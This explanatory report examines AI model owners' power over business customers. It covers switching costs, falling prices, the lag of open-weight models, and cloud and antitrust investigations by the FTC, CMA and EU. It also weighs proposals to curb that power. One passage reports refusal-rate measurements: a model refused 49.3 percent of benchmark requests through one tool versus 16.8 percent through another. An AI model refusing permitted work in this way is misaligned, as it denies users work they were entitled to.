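To detect a rare, targeted limit, an auditor would have to send the kind of work that competitors do. If a limit affects 0.03 percent of traffic, an auditor sending typical requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of triggering it at least once. Requests about flour might never trigger a limit aimed at AI research.

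Recording which model replied matters because an owner's product can handle the same request differently from the owner's API. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a safety filter flagged a request to Fable 5, Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, passed it to Opus 4.8 and noted the switch in a separate log. The API returned a refusal unless the customer had turned on a similar fallback. A competing coding tool without the fallback would have shown its users an error where Claude Code gave an answer.

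The biology software company LatchBio has done part of such an audit. It tested Fable 5.1 on the same benchmarks through Anthropic's Claude Code and through another tool, Pi. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3 percent of the time with Pi and 16.8 percent with Claude Code. The difference more probably comes from how each tool words its requests than from a policy of favoring Claude Code. Such a policy would be unlikely to produce opposite results for two models, and the earlier Opus 5 had refused more often with Claude Code than with Pi on every benchmark that didn't concern biosecurity.

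LatchBio compared tools rather than accounts, so its results can't show whether Anthropic treats competitors differently. An auditor who invented a competing company to test this might break the owner's terms, and real competitors often have negotiated contracts that entitle them to different service. The bakery's software company could avoid both problems by asking a few of its own customers to send the same flour orders from their accounts. If the company's requests were consistently slower than its customers' requests under the same plan, it would have good reason to ask its supplier why.

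## Market data and surveys: whether customers can change supplier

If its supplier serves it badly, the bakery's software company can complain, put up with the service or leave. A supplier has little power over customers who can leave easily. How hard it is to leave depends on how much of the agent the customer has to rebuild and whether another model does the job as well.

### What a bakery chain would have to redo

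The bakery's agent includes much more than a model. Its instructions suit the way one model behaves. If told never to run out of rye before noon, one model may order 5 percent extra and another 30 percent. The agent is also connected to the tills, the mill's website and the rosters, and it has stored notes, such as which shop sells out when the football team plays at home. The shop managers have also learned how to correct it.

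The table shows estimates of what two chains, each with forty shops, would pay to change models. The hours are invented. An engineer costs $100 an hour and a shop manager costs $35. The portable chain keeps the agent's notes in its own database and has saved past decisions to test new models on. The tied-in chain has left the notes with the model owner and has no saved tests.

| What the chain must redo | Portable chain | Tied-in chain |
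|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 20 hours, $2,000 | 80 hours, $8,000 |
| Tool connections | 8 hours, $800 | 48 hours, $4,800 |
| Testing | 40 hours, $4,000 | 120 hours, $12,000 |
| Stored notes | 5 hours, $500 | 40 hours, $4,000 |
| Managers' habits | Half an hour each, $700 | 3 hours each, $4,200 |
| Wrong orders in the first two weeks | $5 per shop per day, $2,800 | $20 per shop per day, $11,200 |
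| **Total** | **$10,800** | **$44,200** |

If the agent uses $300 worth of API calls a month, switching to a competing model at a fifth of the price would save $2,880 a year. At that rate, recovering the cost of switching would take almost four years for the portable chain and about fifteen for the tied-in chain, so a lower price alone would not justify switching either one.

The same figures show how far a supplier could raise its price. Suppose the chain leaves only if moving pays for itself within a year, and a competing model costs $300 a month. The supplier could then charge the portable chain up to $1,200 a month and the tied-in chain nearly $4,000. A public price list gives the chain some protection, because new customers with no ties would see the higher price and go elsewhere.

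The chain has some of these costs even if it keeps its supplier. When the supplier retires a model version, the chain has to test the replacement, and testing a competitor's model at the same time adds less cost than starting the tests from scratch.

Software can also make changing supplier cheaper. *The Inference Bottleneck* notes that businesses increasingly use routing software. AI coding agents could do some of the rebuilding. If they halved the engineers' hours, the tied-in chain's bill would fall to $29,800, but the managers would still have to learn new habits and some early orders would still be wrong.

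### Prices fall fastest for those who change models

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching fixed scores on six tests fell over about three years to early 2025. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the fastest falls were so recent that they may not last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared what it costs to run whole tests and found a slower fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year.

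In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) instead grouped models by price level. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models. These declines are slower because an economy model in 2026 can do much more than one in 2024.

The difference between these estimates is what a customer gains by changing models. If the bakery wants only the ability it has now, and the price of that ability falls fivefold a year, its $300 monthly bill could fall to $60 a month after a year. If it always rents the newest economy model, it would pay about $160 a month for a better model. If it keeps the same version, its bill will fall only if the owner discounts that version.

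The bakery can often benefit from falling prices without changing supplier. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a reading list for company founders, relays OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 is about 75 percent cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5. Competition is one likely reason suppliers pass on such savings.

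But falling prices don't prove that suppliers are weak. Suppliers' costs have fallen too, and Anthropic spends only a small part of its revenue on serving customers. Businesses that want the best model may not see lower bills, because much recent progress came from models that cost more to use, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* acknowledges that hard new tasks can be expensive at first, but predicts that the cost of each will fall quickly.

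### Shares can move while customers stay

Suppliers' market positions have changed quickly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company can't grow that fast if most of the demand is already committed to other suppliers.

Figures for market share come mainly from investors. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical managers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. It estimated that OpenAI's share of business use of models through APIs had fallen from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 32 percent. Yet only 11 percent of those surveyed had changed supplier in the past year. Another 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and the rest had changed nothing.

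Both findings can be true in a growing market. Suppose businesses spend $100 million on models, half of it with one supplier, and spending then triples. If that supplier keeps its original $50 million but wins only $25 million of the $200 million in new spending, its share falls to 25 percent even though no customer has left. A falling share therefore shows that new business is open to competition, but not that an existing customer, such as a bakery that relies on an AI agent it set up two years ago, can change supplier.

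Another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, which holds shares in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025. It found that 37 percent of their companies used five or more models, up from 29 percent a year earlier. Some officers said agents were making it harder to change models, because they had tailored so many instructions to one model. A company that uses several models may still find it hard to replace any of them. For example, a bakery may depend on Gemini to write its menus and on Claude to order its flour.

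### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model gives customers an alternative that its developer can't withdraw once they have a copy. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general ability. Its *Open-weight models* lists longer gaps in some later tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK government's AI safety institute. The undated post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some with questions that outsiders can't see.

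| What the test measured | How far open-weight models were behind | When |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (UK institute) | 4 to 7 months | August 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Nine tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | Undated |
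| Eight tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | Undated |

The longer delay on private questions matters to the bakery because no developer has seen its orders either. A likely cause of the longer delay is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers adjust their models to do well on them.

Even if open-weight models were ten months behind the best closed ones, the lag would rarely matter for an agent that orders flour. If the agent worked well on the best closed model of February 2026, it could probably run on an open-weight model by December. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. But a security firm competing to find software flaws first could lose the contract if its model were half a year behind.

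### What it costs to run a downloaded model

Someone still has to supply the chips. A model can answer requests quickly only if its weights fit in the chips' memory. Their size in gigabytes is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) in billions, times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table assumes four bits per parameter, some spare memory for requests, and a rent of $3 an hour per chip.

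| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | H100 chips rented | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 | $2,190 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 235 billion | 118 GB | 2 | $4,380 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 975 billion | 488 GB | 8 | $17,520 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 24 | $52,560 |

A software company that spends $30,000 a month on API calls for 100 bakeries would therefore pay more if it ran Kimi K3 itself, even before hiring engineers or renting backup chips. It could save money by running one of the smaller models, if that model orders flour well enough. The forty-shop chain, with its $300 bill, couldn't save money by running any of them.

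A cheaper option is to rent the open-weight model from a hosting company, because the host spreads the cost of the chips over many customers. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 percent less. The greater advantage is that several companies can host the same weights, so if one raises its price, the bakery's software company can move to another and keep its instructions and most of its tests.

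Anyone hosting a model still needs chips. Chip rents rose 30 percent in early 2026, and another such rise would add almost $16,000 to the monthly rent for the chips that run Kimi K3. Downloading the weights frees a business from the model's owner, but whoever has scarce chips still has power over it. Small models are an exception, because a business can buy a consumer graphics card to run them and keep using it without anyone's permission. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on such a card matched the best models of a year or less before.

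### Where the open models come from

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the general index, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released the previous August, scored 140.8. American companies also release open-weight models, including Thinking Machines, which released Inkling in July 2026.

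If these developers stopped publishing weights, or their government stopped them, existing copies would keep working, but customers would not get the next versions. A four-month delay would grow to sixteen months within a year if no other open-weight developer took their place. Developers can also withhold the weights of individual models, as Alibaba did when it offered Qwen3-Max only through an API.

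Some buyers can't use these models even while they are available. If a bakery supplies an army base under a contract that forbids Chinese software, the best open-weight model it can use may be much weaker than the one its competitors use. A company selling closed models then has more power over that bakery than over its competitors.

### Cloud customers rarely leave

Cloud services are older than rented AI models and show what can happen once businesses have built their operations on a supplier's system. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, finished investigating them in July 2025. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. More customers used several clouds, but few small and medium-sized ones did, and large customers still spent most of their money with one provider.

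Customers may also stay because they are satisfied, so the CMA looked at profits too. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area. For years, both had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. The CMA concluded that competition wasn't working well. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5 percent too high would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

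Providers charged customers for moving data out, which the CMA considered a significant barrier to switching. At an assumed 9 cents a gigabyte, a bakery would pay $18 to move 200 gigabytes of till records, while a video company would pay $90,000 to move a million gigabytes. Technical differences make switching harder for both, because each cloud has its own features and staff know how to use only some of them.

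The CMA also found that Microsoft had weakened rival cloud providers through the price of software they need. Many businesses run Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, on a cloud. Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for this software than its own cloud customers paid, and they passed on at least part of the cost. The CMA judged their profit margins consistent with partial foreclosure, in which a supplier makes it harder for rivals to compete without shutting them out entirely. Microsoft could do this because customers couldn't or wouldn't give up its software. An AI supplier would be in the same position if businesses couldn't give up its model.

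The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on them. In March 2026 the regulator accepted voluntary steps instead. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed to these changes for UK customers:

- They would charge nothing for moving data when a customer switches even one service, for at least 180 days.
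- They would charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses side by side.
- They would connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing and opened an investigation of its business software in May. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* that both companies had dropped switching fees and begun connecting their data centers by October. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another. It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software and has until February 13, 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

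These steps may not change much. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that abolishing transfer fees does little for competition and that lawmakers should look at how the large providers bundle their products. The bakery's $18 supports the point about fees, but it is too early to know what share of customers will move after the changes, which would settle the question.

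### Europe's right to leave

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers of most cloud and online software services a legal right to leave their provider. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), customers may leave before a minimum term ends, even under an older contract, and providers can't require more than two months' notice. Providers must stop charging for switching by January 12, 2027. *EU Data Act Makes Cloud Portability Mandatory* (Chizhik, 2026) still gave that date in July 2026.

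A provider can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed contract early if it told the customer about the penalty beforehand. Suppose a software company in Stockholm signs a two-year contract at $5,000 a month and leaves after eight months. It has $80,000 of payments left, so a penalty of a quarter of that would be $20,000. *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that such penalties must be proportionate, and that providers may still pass on their costs of moving data when a customer uses two clouds in parallel.

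The law seems to cover a model rented through an API, so the right to leave probably applies. The law would help less with moving the agent itself. The old provider must supply information, technical support and, where appropriate, tools, but it doesn't have to rebuild the service on the new provider's system, as Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, notes. The bakery could take its notes along, but someone would still have to check whether the new model interprets them the same way.

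### Easy substitution or deep dependence?

There is a strong case that model owners have little power over businesses that send simple requests to a model and check the answers. Prices are falling, new customers can choose freely among suppliers, and an open-weight model can do most of the work that models did last year. Cursor, which offered models from several suppliers, kept operating through its dispute with OpenAI.

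The argument that customers become dependent on their supplier rests on what happens after an agent has run a business for a few years. In the worked example, moving would cost a tied-in bakery chain about as much as twelve years of API fees. Cloud customers can stay with one supplier for years even when several large competitors want their business. But moving a cloud system often means rebuilding it, whereas changing a model can take minutes if the customer owns the agent's notes and tests. So who keeps those notes and tests may matter more to the chain than which model it rents.

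Model retirements would be a good test, because they force every customer using the retired version to choose again. If 30 percent of those who had run an agent on it for more than a year moved to another supplier, that would be strong evidence that owners have little hold over them. If only 2 percent moved, while new customers often chose competitors, the more likely explanation would be that the old customers found it hard to leave. It would also help to know whether long-standing customers pay more than new ones for the same service, and how much businesses spent when they moved an agent to another supplier.

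Model owners and cloud marketplaces have most of these records and little reason to publish them, but a regulator could ask for them. The CMA has already sent a questionnaire on how easily developers can switch between cloud services, with answers due on December 3, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). Answers to similar questions about AI models would show whether the bakery's position is typical.

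## Official investigations and proposals to limit owners' power

A regulator can demand internal emails, contracts and board papers that researchers almost never see. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used this power on Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted to know what the three cloud companies had received for investing billions of dollars in the two AI developers.

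### What the FTC found in the partnerships

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on documents the companies supplied up to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff removed many names and often wrote only that "at least one" company did something.

The cloud companies could influence the developers in several ways. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. One contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model through its own API before the model was on the partner's cloud, so that developer couldn't have won the bakery's software company as a direct customer by offering it new models earlier than the cloud company did.

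The developers promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. The FTC collected these publicly reported figures:

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Promised cloud spending | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

This arrangement limited the investors' risk. One cloud company wrote that it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and Google have since grown to more than $100 billion each.

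OpenAI announced its move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and its published code suggests that the move was still unfinished 17 months later. Software written for one company's chips often needs rewriting for another's, and Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft, since it has a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion. A developer that large can leave an arrangement that might bind a smaller developer for years.

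The documents also show that at least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. At least one tracked how often cloud customers used its own models compared with other developers' models, and used the results in business decisions. This is better evidence that suppliers use usage data commercially than anything in the AI suppliers' published policies. However, the FTC doesn't reveal what the decisions were, so they may not have involved copying a competitor.

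The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they did not study the effect on competition because judging it would have required evidence from other companies. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the findings showed how partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* concluded instead that the agency had found nothing. Both conclusions go too far, because the study didn't test for harm and so can't establish it or rule it out.

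### WhatsApp and the rival assistants

The European Commission has ordered Meta to restore access to its messaging service, WhatsApp, for other companies' AI assistants. Businesses can connect their own software to WhatsApp through an API. People could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp until January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*.

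In October 2025 Meta announced new terms that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants, which left only its own, Meta AI. In March 2026 it readmitted them for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban.

An EU antitrust investigation has no deadline and can take years. The European Commission can act sooner only if the company appears, at first sight, to have broken competition law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

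On the first condition, the Commission found that Meta appeared to have dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. Meta also appeared to have abused that position by closing infrastructure it had built for other companies and already let them use. On the second, the Commission feared that smaller assistants would lose their chance to challenge large companies while the market was still forming.

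On June 9, 2026, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp on the old terms. If Meta disobeys, it faces fines of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, as Chan reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI would get for free what many European companies pay for. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

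Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. An appeal doesn't suspend an interim order unless the court decides it should. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* recounts that in 2001 the court suspended an order to license a way of organizing pharmaceutical data, and that the Commission then issued no interim order until 2019.

Rival assistants went without free access for nearly five months. An order within that time is fast for competition law, but too slow for a business such as a bakery that relies on an AI agent to order its flour. The Commission would also find it harder to use this power against a model owner, because it would first have to show that the owner is dominant. EU courts usually presume dominance at a market share of 50 percent or more, and Menlo Ventures estimated that the largest supplier of models to businesses had 32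 percent in 2025.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (June 25, 2026), the European Commission took the preliminary view that both companies' clouds should have this status, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds.

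The Commission's reasons for considering the gatekeeper label included lock-in and high switching costs, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Commission considers classifying AWS and Azure as gatekeepers* (2026). The UK's cloud investigation had found similar problems. Whether the law's duties for gatekeepers would solve them is less certain. When the Commission opened the cases, it also began to examine whether the law is effective against unfair practices in cloud services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s AWS and Microsoft Azure Face EU Probe Into Cloud Power* (2025). The designations concern clouds, not AI models, but they could affect how businesses buy models, because nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies' marketplaces.

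### A hard case for five proposals

Researchers have proposed broader limits on owners' power, which can be compared using a hard case. Suppose a developer sells security testing and its new model is far better than any other at breaking into computer systems. It gives the model to its own testers and a dozen partners but refuses a small competing security firm, citing the danger of misuse. The firm may lose its customers even if the developer's reason is sincere.

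| Proposal | Lever it would weaken | What the refused firm would get |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Access, price and quality | Access, if it has a comparable need |
| Separation | None directly, but it removes a motive for using them against customers | A supplier that no longer competes with it |
| Public compute | Access to chips | Chips to run a different model |
| Public or collective ownership | Potentially all four, by changing who holds them | A different owner, which might also refuse |
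| A wealth fund | None, unless its shares carry votes | At most a dividend for its owners |

### Equal treatment for competitors

Gaston Besanson makes the most detailed proposal in the April 2026 paper *The Inference Bottleneck*, which adds a fourth duty to three that Besanson and Celani had proposed earlier. A model owner would have four duties:

- It may not give its own products materially better service than it gives similar outside customers.
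- It must keep records of which tools its assistant could have chosen, which it chose, and any commercial ties that affected the options.
- It must offer similar customers fair terms and may not punish them for using other suppliers.
- If it restricts a model, it must publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state the technical conditions for wider release.

These duties would apply only to an owner that competes with customers who depend on it and can't easily leave, and only after someone had shown discrimination. Besanson judges that Google and OpenAI already meet every condition. But nobody has published a measurement of either company's service gap, and the paper's estimates don't follow from its formula. The WhatsApp case and the UK's findings about Microsoft's software prices are better evidence that owners sometimes disadvantage competitors, though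 neither involves a rented model.

An owner could also comply by making its own product worse. In the earlier example of the service model, the owner's application got service of 0.90 and its rivals got 0.54. Besanson suggests tolerating a gap of 0.10 to 0.15. The owner could meet the stricter limit by lowering its own service to 0.64. This would help the rivals, but the best product available to users would be worse than before. Besanson accepts that strict equality could discourage investment, and doesn't derive the suggested tolerance from the model.

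The fourth duty decides the hard case. Besanson applied it to Claude Mythos Preview and judged that Anthropic had met the conditions by April 2026, because it had explained the restriction, included Google and Microsoft among the partners, and promised a wider release. This judgment is too lenient to help a small security firm, because including two very large companies doesn't show that everyone with a comparable need got access.

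Someone other than the owner would have to decide who qualifies. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that private control threatens people's rights most when a service is important, hard to replace and opaque, and those affected have no effective review. The refused firm could be in that position. An independent reviewer who could examine the firm's security and hear the owner's reasons in confidence would help it more than a published policy.

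### Separating models from the products built on them

A stricter rule would bar model owners from selling products that compete with their customers' products. The security firm's supplier would then have no testing business to protect, so its safety reason for refusing the firm would be easier to believe. But it could still refuse, and a mistaken refusal would harm the firm just as much.

The coding disputes offer some support for separation, since both Anthropic and OpenAI restricted customers whose tools competed with their own. But separation wouldn't have removed the reason Anthropic gave for cutting Windsurf's access. Anthropic didn't want to supply OpenAI, which would have remained a competing developer even if neither company had sold a coding tool.

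Separation can also raise prices because each company adds its own markup, as in the earlier bakery market. Besanson treats separation as a last resort because it would give up the savings from running both businesses together. A regulator would also have to decide where a model ends and a product begins. It would have to limit shareholdings and revenue sharing too, since the FTC study shows how closely two companies can work together without merging.

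Amazon's promise not to use merchants' private data in its own retail business is a milder measure than splitting a business into separate companies. It separates only the data, but someone has to check that Amazon keeps the promise.

### Publicly owned compute

Governments could buy chips and let researchers and small companies use them. In 2023, companies released 108 foundation models (large models that others can adapt) and universities released 28, according to figures cited by Furendal. Estimated training costs rose from about $900 for Google's first Transformer model in 2017 to about $190 million for its Gemini Ultra in 2023. Marciniak argues that without large-scale computing power, independent researchers may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their best models.

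In a 2023 document quoted by the FTC, a cloud company said it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for a short time and couldn't sign long contracts.

At $3 an hour each, 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $2.6 billion a year. Those chips would provide only about 8 percent of the capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so they wouldn't let a public laboratory match the largest developers. But a single chip can run a model such as gpt-oss-120b, so 100,000 small companies could have one each. Public compute could do much more for the bakery's software company than for a government that wanted to build the world's best model.

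A government that rents 100,000 chips during a shortage takes them from other customers and pushes up the price. Much of its money would then go to the chip owners whose power it wanted to reduce.

The security firm that was refused access could use chips in a public data center to run an open-weight model, which would be roughly half a year behind in cybersecurity. It still couldn't run the withheld model without that model's weights. If an open-weight model later became as dangerous as the withheld one, the data center would have to decide who may run it, and might refuse the same firm.

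### Public and collective ownership

Furendal uses "collective ownership" for a wide range of arrangements. A government could pay prizes for useful models and make the results free to everyone, or offer a public model at a fixed price alongside private ones. Employees could own shares in developers, and citizens' organizations could have seats on their boards. The most radical option is nationalization.

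One argument is that AI companies built their models from shared writing and culture, so everyone deserves part of the value. Furendal acknowledges that this argument supports compensation, which taxes or a basic income could provide without changing who owns the companies. Critics also reply that copying a web page, unlike fencing off a field, leaves the original available to others.

Furendal is more convinced by a different argument, that laws only set outer limits on what companies do, and very rich AI companies may become powerful enough to weaken those laws. Public owners would take part in the decisions themselves. This argument applies the logic of residual control to a whole society.

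There is little evidence that governments could do this well. Furendal points to the Apollo program and Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly. They show that governments can pay for expensive research, but private contractors did much of the work in both, so they are weaker evidence for public ownership.

State ownership could concentrate power further, because the same government might control the best models, the police and the army. Furendal warns that without democratic control, a small political elite could abuse "collective" ownership. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and penalized it for seeking limits on military use, without owning the company. As an independent company, Anthropic could challenge the penalty in court, which a nationalized developer would be unlikely to do. It won one of the two cases.

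Supporters of collective ownership can answer that it does not have to put one government in charge. Several pension funds could own shares in different developers, or a public model could compete with private ones. A public model would give the bakery another supplier, while nationalizing every developer might leave it with only one.

A public owner would have no profit motive for refusing the small security firm, but it might have other reasons. For example, an intelligence agency that uses software flaws for spying may not want everyone to repair them.

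### Funds that spread the returns

A wealth fund would leave the companies in private hands and give the public a share of their profits. Furendal discusses government funds that buy shares and "citizens' funds" to which companies must give some of their shares. The money could pay for a basic income or public services if automation reduced the wages that governments tax. Under a voluntary version, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, but Furendal expects such promises to remain empty.

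A public fund's advantage over a tax is mainly political, because people may see a dividend from something they own as more legitimate than money taken from a company and given to them. The dividends could be small for a long time. If a US fund owned a tenth of AI companies worth a combined $5 trillion and paid out 4 percent of its value a year, it would distribute $20 billion, or about $59 for each of 340 million people.

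Under a public fund, the bakery would still face the same prices and terms of use. Amazon owns about 15 percent of Anthropic without ordinary voting rights, so a fund with the same kind of shares would have money at stake but little say in the company's decisions. A fund could also make other limits on owners harder to pass, because rules that reduced AI companies' profits would reduce everyone's dividend. In the hard case, the fund would earn more if excluding the security firm were profitable.

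### When openness and safety conflict

Proposals to limit owners' power often try to give more people access to models, while safety restrictions limit access. These aims do not really conflict when a model is used for a task like ordering flour, but they can when it is able to break into hospitals' computers, because a small security firm and a criminal gang may both want that capability.

People who favor openness argue that defenders need the best tools too, and that outsiders must be able to test a company's claims. They also argue that an owner is a poor judge of which applicants to trust if it competes with them. Those who favor restrictions reply that an owner can later grant access to a firm it refused, but can't recall weights that have been downloaded. Both sides can point out that only about 4 percent of the flaws on Anthropic's list were marked as fixed. The low share suggests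 that the partners and maintainers needed more help, but also more time before attackers got the model.

Besanson proposes comparing the harm a restriction prevents with the cost of lost competition. For example, unrestricted release of a model might cause $1 billion of damage, while restricting it would cost excluded firms and their customers $100 million. The restriction would be clearly worthwhile if it prevented 60 percent of the damage, or $600 million. It would do more harm than good if it prevented only 5 percent, or $50 million, because attackers could already use a similar model.

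The second situation becomes more likely as open-weight models catch up, so a restriction justified in April may no longer be justified by November. Regular review would therefore matter as much as the original decision. But the estimates would be very uncertain, and the owner would have most of the information needed to make them.

### Whether it is too early to intervene

Some officials think new rules for AI are premature. Ferguson (2025) warned in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC "must not charge headlong to regulate AI". He argued that regulation could stifle the technology or drive it abroad, and that AI may be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology companies. He and Melissa Holyoak also objected to the FTC study's section on possible future effects, which he considered speculation from a narrow sample.

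The market for models gives this view considerable support. Prices have fallen quickly, market shares have shifted, and open-weight models are often only months behind the leading models. A rule written for today's largest suppliers could protect them from competition if it required audits that a new developer couldn't afford.

When Teresa Ribera, the EU commissioner responsible for the WhatsApp order, announced it, she argued against waiting because competition can disappear before an investigation ends. Besanson says antitrust cases usually take 5 to 10 years. Cloud customers rarely leave their suppliers, and farmers used Deere's equipment for many years before regulators secured a promise of better repair tools. If businesses build their operations around one model in the same way, rules that arrive in 2033 may come too late for many of them.

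Regulators therefore have a stronger case for acting on cloud services, where they have found that few customers switch providers, than on models that a customer can replace in an afternoon. Collecting evidence is less risky than either acting or not acting. Ferguson himself voted to publish the FTC study because it contained useful information from company documents. A new study could compare the service that owners give their own products with the service that competing customers receive, and examine what product teams do with usage data, without requiring any company to change how it operates.
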